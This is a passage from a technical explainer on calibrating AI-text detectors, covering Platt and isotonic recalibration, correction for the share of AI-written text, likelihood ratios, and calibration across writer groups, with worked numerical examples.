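The Platt fit can be done by hand. The observed shares of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 have logits of 1.99, 0 and −1.99. Plotted against the detector's logits of 6, 4 and 2, they lie on a straight line with slope $a=1.99/2\approx 1.00$ and intercept $b=-4a\approx -3.98$. The fitted function is $\sigma(1.00z-3.98)$, so the detector's only real error was that its logits were about 4 too high.

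Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it cannot remove the shift. The best temperature, $T\approx 9$, moves all three scores towards 0.5 but still leaves the group with 12% AI text at 0.56. Log loss falls from 1.54 to 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. Platt scaling lowers it to 0.48. Neither method changes the AUC of 0.84.

Real scores rarely fall on a line like this, so software searches for the $a$ and $b$ that minimise log loss on the held-out texts. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is zero:

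$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)=0.$$

The average probability after Platt scaling therefore equals the share of AI text in the set used for fitting. Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee this. In the example, it gives an average probability of 0.61, though half of the texts are AI-written.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores and assumes nothing else about the shape of the distortion. An isotonic reliability diagram plots this same function. It minimises every proper loss among non-decreasing functions, at least on the texts it was fitted to.

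Because the steps create ties, scikit-learn recommends Platt scaling to users who need to preserve the ranking exactly. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) suggests connecting the fitted points with straight lines instead of steps, which breaks most of the ties among new texts.

Interpolation doesn't help at the top of the scale, where many AI-text detector scores fall. If the highest-scoring text in the fitting set is AI-written, isotonic regression gives probability 1 to every later text that scores as high or higher. Menon and colleagues call this too optimistic. If even one of those later texts is human-written, the log loss is infinite. Developers who use isotonic regression should cap its output below 1, at a level that depends on how many texts the top step contains.

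### From a raw statistic to a probability

Zero-shot detectors don't produce a probability in the first place, so for them this step isn't optional. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, describe a platform for comparing detectors that does it by one-dimensional logistic regression. The platform computes each training text's statistic $s_i$, such as its Binoculars score, and fits

$$p_i=\sigma(\alpha s_i+\beta)$$

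by choosing the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the lowest log loss. This is Platt scaling in its original form, applied to an output that can be any number.

Kull and colleagues show when the formula is exactly right. If the statistic has a bell-shaped distribution in each class, with the same variance $v$ and means $m_{\text{AI}}$ and $m_{\text{human}}$, then for equal numbers of human and AI texts

$$\alpha=\frac{m_{\text{AI}}-m_{\text{human}}}{v},$$

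and the probability is 0.5 halfway between the means. Suppose Binoculars scores averaged 0.8 for AI texts and 1.0 for human texts, each with a standard deviation of 0.08. (These numbers are made up.) Then $\alpha=-0.2/0.0064\approx-31$, and the midpoint is 0.9. The capybara paragraph, with its score of 0.73, gets a probability of 0.995, and a text that scores 1.1 gets 0.002. The arbitrary sigmoid of $-B$ gave these two texts 0.33 and 0.25. The order is the same, but the fitted slope reflects how far apart the two kinds of text actually are.

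If the variances differ, a straight line is the wrong shape. The error tends to be worst far from the midpoint, where it is hard to detect because there are few texts of the rarer class.

Li and colleagues tested 26 detectors on 2,000 texts, half written by humans and half by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They split the texts 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. One zero-shot statistic, the entropy of the predicted next words, had an AUC of 0.18 but an accuracy of 72.5%. Those figures are compatible only if the verdicts reverse the order of the scores, presumably because the fitted $\alpha$ was negative. Fitting a logistic regression sets the sign of $\alpha$ automatically, so a statistic that is lower for machine text doesn't have to be reversed by hand.

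The results for TOCSIN, another detector in the comparison, are less reassuring. Its AUC was 0.95, but its accuracy and F1 score imply that it flagged 98 of the 100 AI texts in the test set and 80 of the 100 human ones. A different threshold would have caught 79 AI texts while wrongly flagging at most one human text. Either the fit or the choice of threshold went wrong, and the published measures don't show which. They include accuracy, F1 and AUC but no log loss, Brier score or ECE, so readers can't use them to check whether any of the fitted probabilities are accurate.

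Fine-tuned detectors may also need recalibration, although the platform skips this step for them on the grounds that they already output probabilities ready for decisions. In the platform's own results, MPU, a fine-tuned detector with an AUC of 0.999, flagged all 100 AI texts but also 19 of the 100 human ones. A different threshold would have caught 98 AI texts while flagging at most one human text. MPU's scores therefore seem to be shifted in one direction, which an intercept would correct.

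### Why the texts must be held out

A detector scores its own training texts more accurately than new ones. A recalibration function fitted to those training scores therefore treats high scores as almost never wrong and, according to scikit-learn's documentation, pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1. If the detector classifies all its training texts correctly, the best slope $a$ is infinite, for the same reason that further training keeps pushing the scores towards 0 and 1. Recalibration then makes the overconfidence worse.

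Platt scaling also has no finite solution if the held-out texts are so easy that every AI text scores above every human one. Platt avoided this by softening the labels. With $N_1$ AI texts and $N_0$ human texts, he replaced the label 1 with $\frac{N_1+1}{N_1+2}$ and the label 0 with $\frac{1}{N_0+2}$. For fifty texts of each kind, the targets are 0.98 and 0.02, so the fit no longer pushes the probabilities all the way to 0 and 1. A developer could also treat the perfect separation as a warning and look for harder texts.

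When labelled texts are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The developer divides the texts into, for example, five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every text has a score from a network that was not trained on it. This requires training five networks, so for a large fine-tuned detector it is usually simpler to set some texts aside for recalibration. The developer then needs another set to measure the result, because the loss on the texts used to fit the recalibration is misleadingly low, especially after isotonic regression. Passages from the same essay or author should stay in the same set, because otherwise the held-out texts are not entirely new to the detector.

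### How many texts

scikit-learn's guide puts the point at which isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better at roughly 1,000 examples. Below that it is prone to overfitting.

For Platt scaling, a rough calculation shows what the number depends on. If the slope is known, the standard error of the intercept is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

A text with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum of $p(1-p)$, while one with a probability of 0.999 adds only 0.001. The precision of recalibration therefore depends on the number of doubtful texts rather than the total. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.05, a recalibrated probability of 0.90 could plausibly be anything from 0.87 to 0.92 with 1,000 labelled texts, or from 0.83 to 0.94 with 200. A detector that separates the texts better needs more of them to reach the same precision. If its average is 0.01, even 1,000 texts leave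 the wider range of 0.83 to 0.94.

As with the solar flare forecasts, recalibration can change which classifier looks best. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that neural networks and bagged trees predicted well-calibrated probabilities without recalibration, but boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after it.

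### The PAN 2026 system

*Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Shantanu Thorat's description of a contest entry, gives the fullest account of recalibrating an AI-text detector for new texts. PAN deliberately made its 2026 test difficult. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), texts might be obfuscated, and the language models had instructions to change their style.

Thorat fine-tuned two large networks, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on about 1.2 million texts, using a ranking loss based on the two-way partial AUC instead of log loss. Menon and colleagues had argued for a similar plan in 2012, with isotonic regression as the second step. They proved that if a classifier ranks as well as possible and is also calibrated, its scores are the true probabilities, so it makes sense to learn the ranking first and the scale afterwards. The plan relies on the second step because a ranking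 loss does little to put the scores at the right level.

For that step Thorat collected 25,938 texts from thirteen datasets, with at most 2,000 from each so that no dataset would dominate. About 62% of the texts were AI-written. Temperature scaling on them gave $T=2.15$, so ModernBERT had been considerably overconfident. At that temperature a score of 0.99 becomes 0.89.

The rescaled scores then went into MCGrad, a recalibration method developed at Meta, which Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe. MCGrad looks at other features of each case besides the score, with the aim of making the probabilities right within groups as well as overall. It works in rounds. In round $t$ it fits a set of small decision trees, $h_t$, which add a correction to the logit $F$:

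$$F_t=\theta_t\left(F_{t-1}+h_t(x,f_{t-1})\right).$$

Here $x$ stands for the features, $f_{t-1}$ is the probability from the previous round, and $\theta_t$ is a rescaling factor close to 1. MCGrad stops when the log loss on a validation set no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, it returns the original scores.

Thorat gave MCGrad three extra features, each from a tiny network trained on a different dataset. These networks draw some of their weights at random on every run, so the spread of a text's scores over five runs indicates how uncertain each network's score is. With these features, two texts with the same ModernBERT score can get different probabilities, so recalibration can change the ranking and reduce refinement error as well as calibration error.

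In the results table, PAN's Brier column is again 1 minus the Brier score, and the overall score averages that value, the AUC and three measures of the verdicts. ELOQUENT is a separate set of texts from a companion contest.

| Test set | System | AUC | 1 − Brier score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN 2026 | ModernBERT | 0.994 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| PAN 2026 | ModernBERT with MCGrad | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
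| PAN 2026 | DeBERTa | 0.989 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| ELOQUENT | ModernBERT | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.920 |
| ELOQUENT | ModernBERT with MCGrad | 0.943 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| ELOQUENT | DeBERTa | 0.982 | 0.822 | 0.877 |

On the PAN 2026 texts, recalibration cut ModernBERT's Brier score from 0.042 to 0.030 with almost no change in AUC. The entry came second, 0.001 behind the winner, and had the best Brier result of any team. On ELOQUENT the AUC rose, but the Brier score got worse.

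The published measures are detailed enough to work out roughly what happened. On PAN 2026, ModernBERT's main error was flagging human texts as AI-written. It flagged about a fifth of them, and MCGrad reduced that to about a tenth. On ELOQUENT, where about 95% of the texts were AI-written, its main error was missing AI texts. It missed about 12% of them without MCGrad and about 16% with it. The correction lowered doubtful scores, which helped on PAN 2026 but hurt on ELOQUENT. All the changed verdicts must come from MCGrad's trees, since temperature scaling moves no score across 0.5. Thorat doesn't report results for temperature scaling alone, so its share of the Brier improvement is unknown.

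Thorat also tested the system on twelve other datasets, and the overall score rose on only six. The largest gain was on PAN's 2025 validation texts, and the fitting set had included PAN's training texts from the same year. On the three datasets that had supplied ModernBERT's training texts, the Brier score got slightly worse. The network was probably less overconfident on such familiar text, so the correction was too strong there. Two of the three had also contributed texts to the fitting set, but the single correction was a compromise among all thirteen datasets in that set.

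DeBERTa is more worrying. Thorat left it uncalibrated because it already did well on the fitting texts. On PAN 2026 its AUC was 0.989, close to ModernBERT's, yet its Brier score was 0.148, compared with 0.188 for always answering 0.75, the approximate share of AI text. DeBERTa flagged almost no human texts but missed about 27% of the AI ones, so its scores were too low, whereas ModernBERT's had been too high. Raising its logits would have repaired much of this, but knowing that would have required labelled texts from the new set. Recalibrating on the original fitting texts might have changed little, because the scores looked fine there.

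Meta's experience with MCGrad is similar, on classifiers unrelated to AI text. In live tests, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, which, unlike MCGrad, uses only the score. On another 120 models, log loss improved for 88.7% and ECE for 86%, but for the worst tenth, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues traced most of the bad cases they examined to mistakes in how engineers had specified the training and test data, including pairs of sets that clearly came from different populations. MCGrad's early stopping protects against overfitting but not against new data that differ from the validation set, which are common for a detector used on the open internet.

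MCGrad also has a safeguard that other recalibration methods could use. By default, it splits off a group of texts only if $p(1-p)$ adds up to at least 20 within the group. That takes 80 texts with a probability of 0.5, but about 20,000 texts with a probability of 0.999. A rule based only on the number of texts would let the trees push the probabilities of a small group of high-scoring texts to 1.

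### Another meaning of "calibration"

Some papers on AI-text detection use "calibration" for adjustments meant to improve the ranking. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Markov-informed calibration" that adjusts the score a zero-shot detector gives to each token before averaging them. The researchers observed that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores at the start of a text are unstable, so their method pulls each token's score towards those of its neighbours and gives the first tokens less weight. It has only four learned weights, which makes it hard to overfit.

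The gains can be large. On student essays and counterparts written by six language models, DetectGPT's average AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.92. For a simpler detector based on text likelihood, the AUC rose only from 0.96 to 0.98, but the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 52% to 78%. Platt scaling with a positive slope could not have changed any of these figures.

Wu and colleagues judge their method by how well it ranks texts, using AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR. A detector improved by their method may still need Platt scaling before anyone reads its output as a probability. The two steps can be used together because the method can reduce refinement error and Platt scaling removes calibration error.

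## How the share of AI text changes what a score means

Recalibration fits a detector's probabilities to one collection of texts, including that collection's mix of human and AI writing. If the mix changes, the probabilities become wrong, even if the texts are otherwise the same in kind. Developers often test on sets that are half AI-written, while a teacher may be marking a pile in which AI wrote one essay in twenty. A teacher who knows the share of AI text in the pile can correct the probabilities without any labelled essays.

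### The correction

Let $s$ be a text's score and $\pi$ the prevalence. Bayes' theorem in odds form is

$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid s)}{P(\text{human}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{AI})}{P(s\mid\text{human})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of AI authorship after seeing the score. The last factor is the prior odds, the odds before seeing it. The factor between them is the likelihood ratio, which equals the slope of the ROC curve at that score and doesn't depend on the share of AI text.

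If a detector is calibrated on a test set, the odds $s/(1-s)$ equal the likelihood ratio times the test set's prior odds. To move to another pile, divide by the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones. In logarithms,

$$\text{new logit}=\text{old logit}+\text{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}})-\text{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. On a balanced test set the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 19. If 5% of texts are AI-written, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1 and the probability that the text is AI-written is 0.50. If 1% are AI-written, the posterior odds are 19 to 99 and the probability is 0.16. The table lists the probabilities for other scores.

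| Score on a balanced set | 1% AI | 5% AI | 20% AI | 80% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.9997 |

The correction adds the same constant to every logit, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept that needs no fitting. It preserves the order of the texts, so the AUC stays the same, as do the TPR and FPR at a given cut in the ranking.

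The chance that a flag is correct depends on the share of AI text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-written, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. These percentages match those for a score of 0.95 because the score and the flag both have a likelihood ratio of 19.

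Suppose the same detector gives a score of 0.95 to the texts it flags and 0.05 to the rest. On a balanced set, it is calibrated and has a log loss of 0.199. On a set with 5% AI text, its uncorrected log loss is still 0.199, the same as for giving every text a probability of 5%. Correcting the two scores to 0.50 and 0.003 lowers the log loss to 0.083.

### When more than the proportions change

The correction assumes that the texts within each class stay the same while only their proportions change. Statisticians call this prior shift or label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people are ill but the symptoms stay the same. The assumption is safe when an evaluator takes a balanced sample from a large collection and then applies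 the detector to the rest. It is less safe over time, because the share of AI text often grows when people take up new models, and new models produce different text.

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, separate the two effects for detectors of AI-generated images. In the terms used here, the full correction to the logit for a text $x$ is

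$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x\mid\text{AI})}{P_{\text{old}}(x\mid\text{AI})}-\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x\mid\text{human})}{P_{\text{old}}(x\mid\text{human})}+\text{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}})-\text{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The prevalence correction keeps only the last two terms. Those terms were zero in the tests because the training and test sets were both balanced, but the detectors still tended to classify fakes from unfamiliar generators as real.

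Their remedy assumes that real images haven't changed and that the first term is about the same for every fake, so one constant can correct all the logits. This can be exactly true only if the new fakes occupy part of the range the old ones covered, but it may be a workable approximation. They use labelled images to choose the constant that minimises the sum of the two error rates. This gives a good threshold for a balanced mix, but a user would still have to correct for prevalence to get a probability.

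A similar change in text could easily make the corrected probabilities wrong. Suppose students switch to a new model whose essays score around 0.95 only a quarter as often as the old model's did. The likelihood ratio at that score falls from 19 to 4.75. If 20% of the essays are AI-written, the true probability is 0.54, but the table gives 0.83. The AI essays that no longer score around 0.95 will get other scores, probably lower ones, where the corrected probabilities will be too low.

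Editing tools can change the AI class as much as a new model can. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash write or rewrite abstracts of papers from 2023 to 2025, then scored them with Pangram 3.2. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that the model wrote from the article and 80% of those it only reworked from the original abstract. After a "humanizer", a program meant to disguise AI text, had processed the AI abstracts, Pangram flagged 3.4% of them. The likelihood ratio of a flag therefore depends heavily on which of these texts make up the AI class.

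A change of genre can change the human-written text as well as the share of AI text, and it is often hard to tell which has changed. Among the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or their own prose may get higher scores. Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, 74 of which were in theology, so theology's older style can't explain the 26.6% rate. That points to AI use, unless theologians' own style has changed since. Karr and colleagues rightly don't count the recent flags as false positives.

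If only the share of AI text has changed since the test set, the histogram of new scores must be a weighted average of the test set's human and AI histograms. If no weighting comes close, something else has changed too. A close match is weaker evidence that only the share has changed, because a new kind of text can also produce one.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

The obvious estimate of prevalence, the share of texts flagged, can be far off. In a pile with 5% AI text, Schnell's detector would flag 9.5%, and half of the flagged texts would be human-written. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both kinds of error:

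$$\hat\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}=\frac{0.095-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=0.05.$$

Elazar and Antoniak apply it to scientific papers in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026). They measure the FPR on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assume that the detector catches every AI paper. If it misses some, their estimate of the prevalence is too low. For example, with a true TPR of 60%, an FPR of 5% and a true prevalence of 5%, they would estimate a prevalence of 2.9%.

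*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates prevalence from the scores instead of the flags. The method starts from the test set's prevalence and averages the new texts' scores. It takes that average as the new prevalence, corrects every score to it, and averages again, repeating until the estimate settles. For the detector that displays 0.95 or 0.05, the first four estimates in the 5% pile are 13.6%, 7.9%, 6.3% and 5.6%, and they converge to 5.0%. At that prevalence, the method corrects the score of 0.95 to 0.50.

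The estimate it approaches is the value of $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \ln\left(\pi\,\Lambda_i+1-\pi\right),$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is the likelihood ratio of text $i$. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure could stop at a merely local maximum, but Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the function is concave, so that can't happen. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* uses the same principle without a detector, as the 2026 study describes: it compares how often words occur in human text and in AI paraphrases, and finds the mixture of the two that makes a corpus of papers or peer reviews most likely.

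Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on balanced artificial data, then used it to estimate the share of one class in sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share was 10%, the iterative method gave 14.7% on average, and a method based on error rates, like Rogan and Gladen's, gave 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the iterative estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached by correcting them with the true share.

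Raw detector scores allow a simpler estimate of the share of AI text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tracks the mean Fast-DetectGPT score of online communities. If AI posts score $S$ units higher than human posts on average, a rise of $\delta$ in a community's mean corresponds to a rise of $\delta/S$ in its share of AI posts. This method requires no calibration, but $S$ has to be right for the models people use.

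### How miscalibration misleads the estimate

The iterative method treats the scores as calibrated. Suppose the two-score detector outputs 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, with the same ranking and the same errors. In the 5% pile, the estimated share of AI text is now 8.7%, and the "corrected" probability for a flagged text is 0.90, though only half of the flagged texts are AI-written. The exaggerated score inflates both the estimated prevalence and the likelihood ratio.

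The error is even larger when every score is too high. If the detector adds 2 to its original logits, the estimate settles at 14.9%. Temperature scaling can't remove a shift like this. Alexandari and colleagues found that it left systematic bias in image classifiers, and that adding a bias term for each class gave better estimates. With two classes, their method is Platt scaling. They also recommend starting from the average score on held-out texts rather than the true share of each class. In the shifted example, this lowers the estimate from 14.9% to 11.1%, but the detector still needs recalibrating.

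Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested the algorithm on text classifiers in 129,500 two-class runs. With uncalibrated classifiers, it increased the average error in the prevalence estimates by 72.7%. With classifiers recalibrated by Platt scaling, it reduced that error by 43.5% and the Brier score by 33%. None of the classifiers was an AI-text detector, but these are the best available measurements of how much the algorithm depends on calibration. With five classes, the algorithm made the prevalence estimates worse on average even for calibrated classifiers, so it may be risky for detectors that add a "mixed" class.

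Recalibrating a detector on the old kind of text won't help if its scores no longer separate human from AI writing in the new texts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested off-the-shelf detectors on academic sentences with a known share of AI text. Whatever the true share, RADAR labelled almost everything as AI and Fast-DetectGPT only a small part. When the flag rate hardly changes with the share of AI text, the TPR and FPR are nearly equal, so Rogan and Gladen's formula, which divides by their difference, divides by almost zero.

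Researchers can allow for some of these problems by treating the error rates as uncertain. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million web pages with an open version of Pangram, and the English ones with Binoculars too. Their statistical model estimates the detectors' error rates from labelled benchmarks and from pages older than 2022. It lets the error rates vary with language, and the false positive rate also vary with features such as text length and type of site. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. But their estimates for 2019, when there was hardly any such text, range from 0.8% to 4.9% for different parts of the web, so errors of a few percentage points probably remain.

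### Reporting the likelihood ratio

A vendor can't know the share of AI essays in every school, but it could report the likelihood ratio and let whoever has to decide supply the prior odds. Instead of "95% AI", it would report that scores like this are 19 times as common among AI essays as among human ones.

This is established practice in forensic speech and text comparison, where the question is usually whether a particular person produced a recording or document. For its 2012 speaker evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency, required systems to output the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It stopped asking for a yes-or-no decision, because users can derive a threshold from the ratio. A detector's user can do the same. With $c$ again as the harm of a false accusation and $1-c$ as the harm of a miss, the rule is to flag a text when

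$$\Lambda>\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss and 5% of essays are AI-written, the likelihood-ratio threshold for flagging an essay is $9\times19=171$. That corresponds to a score of 0.994 on a balanced set.

To get the likelihood ratio from a recalibrated score, the developer has to divide the score's odds by the prior odds of AI text in the recalibration set. About 62% of the texts that Thorat used to recalibrate the PAN 2026 entry were AI-written. With that mix, a calibrated score of 0.95 would mean a likelihood ratio of about 12.

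Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed a measure for such ratios, the log-likelihood-ratio cost. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives the formula for authorship comparison. For $N_1$ AI texts and $N_0$ human texts it becomes

$$C_{\text{llr}}=\frac12\left[\frac1{N_1}\sum_{\text{AI}}\log_2\left(1+\frac1{\Lambda_i}\right)+\frac1{N_0}\sum_{\text{human}}\log_2\left(1+\Lambda_j\right)\right].$$

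At even prior odds, a ratio of $\Lambda$ gives a probability of $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, so each term is an ordinary log loss in base 2. Averaging the classes separately makes the result independent of the test set's mix of AI and human text. A detector that always reports a ratio of 1 provides no evidence and has a cost of 1. The calibrated two-score detector has a cost of 0.29, and its overconfident version 0.35. ELECTRA's log loss of 0.866 on the balanced HC3 set would give it a cost of 1.25, which is worse than providing no evidence. Brümmer and du Preez show how to split the cost into discrimination and calibration components.

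The case for likelihood ratios is strong when the detector is one of several pieces of evidence. Suppose a score of 0.95 and a prevalence of 20% give odds of 4.75 that AI wrote an essay. The student then produces a draft history that is five times as likely if the student wrote the essay as if AI did. Dividing by five gives odds of 0.95, or a probability of 0.49, assuming that the history and the score are independent for either kind of author. It would be much harder to combine the draft history with a percentage that already includes a vendor's unknown prior.

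However, a teacher may read "19 times as common" as "19 to 1 that AI wrote it". This confuses the probability of the evidence given the author with the probability of the author given the evidence, and implicitly assumes even prior odds. Schnell expects most readers to make a similar mistake with percentages, by taking "98% AI-generated" for a posterior probability. No study seems to have directly tested how teachers would read a detector's likelihood ratios. A safer display would give the ratio along with the probability that AI wrote the essay at several prevalences, such as 16% if one essay in a hundred is AI-written, 50% if one in twenty is, and 83% if one in five is.

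Likelihood ratios also depend on the test texts. As Schnell points out, there is no single distribution of human writing or of AI writing, so a ratio always compares particular writers with particular models. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) therefore recommends validating on texts that match the conditions of the case as closely as possible.

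### Whose prevalence applies to one writer?

Every writer belongs to many groups, each with its own share of AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most central sites of the web contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites and 24% overall. A page that scored 0.95 on a balanced set would have a probability of 0.71 of containing AI text using the share for central sites, 0.88 using the share for the least connected sites, and 0.86 using the overall share. Similarly, if 5% of essays at a student's university and 20% of essays in the student's course were AI-written, an essay with the same score would have a probability of 0.50 using the university's share and 0.83 using the course's.

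The narrower group usually resembles the case more closely, but its share of AI text is harder to estimate. With 30 essays and Schnell's detector, the standard error of Rogan and Gladen's estimate is about six percentage points when the true share is 5%, so a course of that size can't supply a useful prior on its own. The institution's figure is steadier but averages over courses that may differ widely. A hierarchical model, the kind Visokay and colleagues use for the web, is a compromise that pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average.

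The relevant prevalence also depends on which essays a teacher checks. If the teacher checks only essays that already look suspicious, it is the share of AI text among those essays, which is presumably higher than in the whole course. But the teacher can't then count the suspicion again as separate evidence. Polished, predictable prose may have caused both the suspicion and the high score, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would then exaggerate the odds.

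A prior for the individual student would be the most relevant, but there is rarely a frequency to base it on. Someone has to judge it from supervised writing, earlier work and knowledge of the student, and they could easily give too much weight to a reputation for cheating. Using the course's prevalence instead raises a question of fairness that probability theory doesn't settle, because it makes an innocent student look guiltier when classmates have used AI. The prevalence is a reasonable basis for deciding which essays to read more closely, but a poor one for punishment.

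When a student may be accused, it seems better to start from a deliberately low prior and raise it only with evidence about that student. Schnell suggests drafts, notes and an oral explanation of the work, which provide information the finished text lacks. The evidence also has to address the actual charge, since a student may have used AI in a way the course allowed.

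## Calibration by length, genre and writer, and when to withhold a verdict

Correcting for prevalence adjusts every score by the same rule, so it isn't enough if the detector's errors depend on the writer. Suppose a detector gives each of 2,000 essays a score of 0.9 or 0.1, and a fifth of the essays come from people writing in a second language.

| Score | Writers | Essays | AI-written | Observed share |
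|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | First language | 800 | 752 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | Second language | 200 | 148 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | First language | 800 | 96 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | Second language | 200 | 4 | 0.02 |

Of the 1,000 essays scored 0.9, 900 are AI-written, and of the 1,000 scored 0.1, 100 are. The detector is therefore calibrated on the whole set, with an ECE of zero, but only because the errors for first-language and second-language writers cancel, as they did for long essays and short posts in the earlier example. Both scores are too low for first-language writers and too high for second-language writers, whose ECE is 0.12. If a second-language writer's essay scores 0.9, the chance that a person wrote it is 26%, rather than the 10% the score implies. The detector also flags 21% of the human essays by second-language writers (52 of 248), compared with 6.4% of those by first-language writers (48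 of 752).

### Multicalibration

In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration. It requires that, for every group $G$ on a list and every score $p$,

$$P(Y=1\mid \text{score}=p,\ \text{text}\in G)\approx p$$

to within a chosen tolerance. The groups may overlap, so the same text can count as a short text, a chemistry report and a second-language essay.

The basic algorithm looks for a group and a score where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shifts the scores there by the gap, and repeats. If the shifted texts make up a share $w$ of the set and the gap is $g$, the shift lowers the Brier score by $wg^2$, so the search has to end. In the example, changing 0.9 to 0.74 for second-language writers affects a tenth of the essays and lowers the Brier score by $0.1\times0.16^2\approx0.0026$. MCGrad, which recalibrated the PAN 2026 entry, uses decision trees for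 the same purpose.

The guarantee covers only groups that someone has listed or that the algorithm can construct from its inputs. If a detector receives only the text, a correction for the writer's first language would have to rely on clues in the prose.

Each group also needs enough labelled texts. Measuring the share of AI text at a score near 0.9 to within three percentage points takes about 400 texts. Five genres, three length bands, two language backgrounds and ten score ranges make 300 combinations, which would take about 120,000 texts. Checking genre, length and background separately takes only about 20,000, because each text counts towards one genre, one length band and one background. But this could miss an error confined to short chemistry reports by second-language writers.

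A detector can be calibrated within each group and still have different false-positive rates across groups. Suppose a detector scores every essay either 0.9 or 0.1, flags those that score 0.9, and is perfectly calibrated in two courses. In a course where half of the essays are AI-written, half score 0.9, and the detector flags 10% of the human essays. In a course where 18% are AI-written, a tenth score 0.9, and it flags 1.2% of the human essays. An honest student is therefore about eight times as likely to be flagged in the course with more AI use. A school that finds this unfair has to choose between calibration within each course and equal false-positive rates, because it can't have both unless the courses have the same share of AI-written essays or the detector is perfect.

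### Genre

In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) tested how well a classifier's probabilities transfer between groups of Russian texts. The collection has 1,079 texts from four language models and 803 human texts published before 2022. The classifier is a logistic regression on 22 features of style and layout. Each of the 18 tests held out one group, such as a genre, a language model or a type of prompt. The table shows five of these tests. "Search-optimised" articles are written to appear high in search results.

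| Held-out group | AI texts | Human texts | AUC | Brier score | ECE | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised articles | 360 | 623 | 0.943 | 0.180 | 0.197 | 31.0% |
| Free prose | 0 | 572 | undefined | 0.067 | 0.173 | 9.3% |
| Texts by DeepSeek's model | 270 | 392 | 0.996 | 0.038 | 0.102 | 3.6% |
| Texts by NVIDIA's model | 269 | 392 | 0.990 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 3.6% |
| Analytical articles | 359 | 392 | 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 2.6% |

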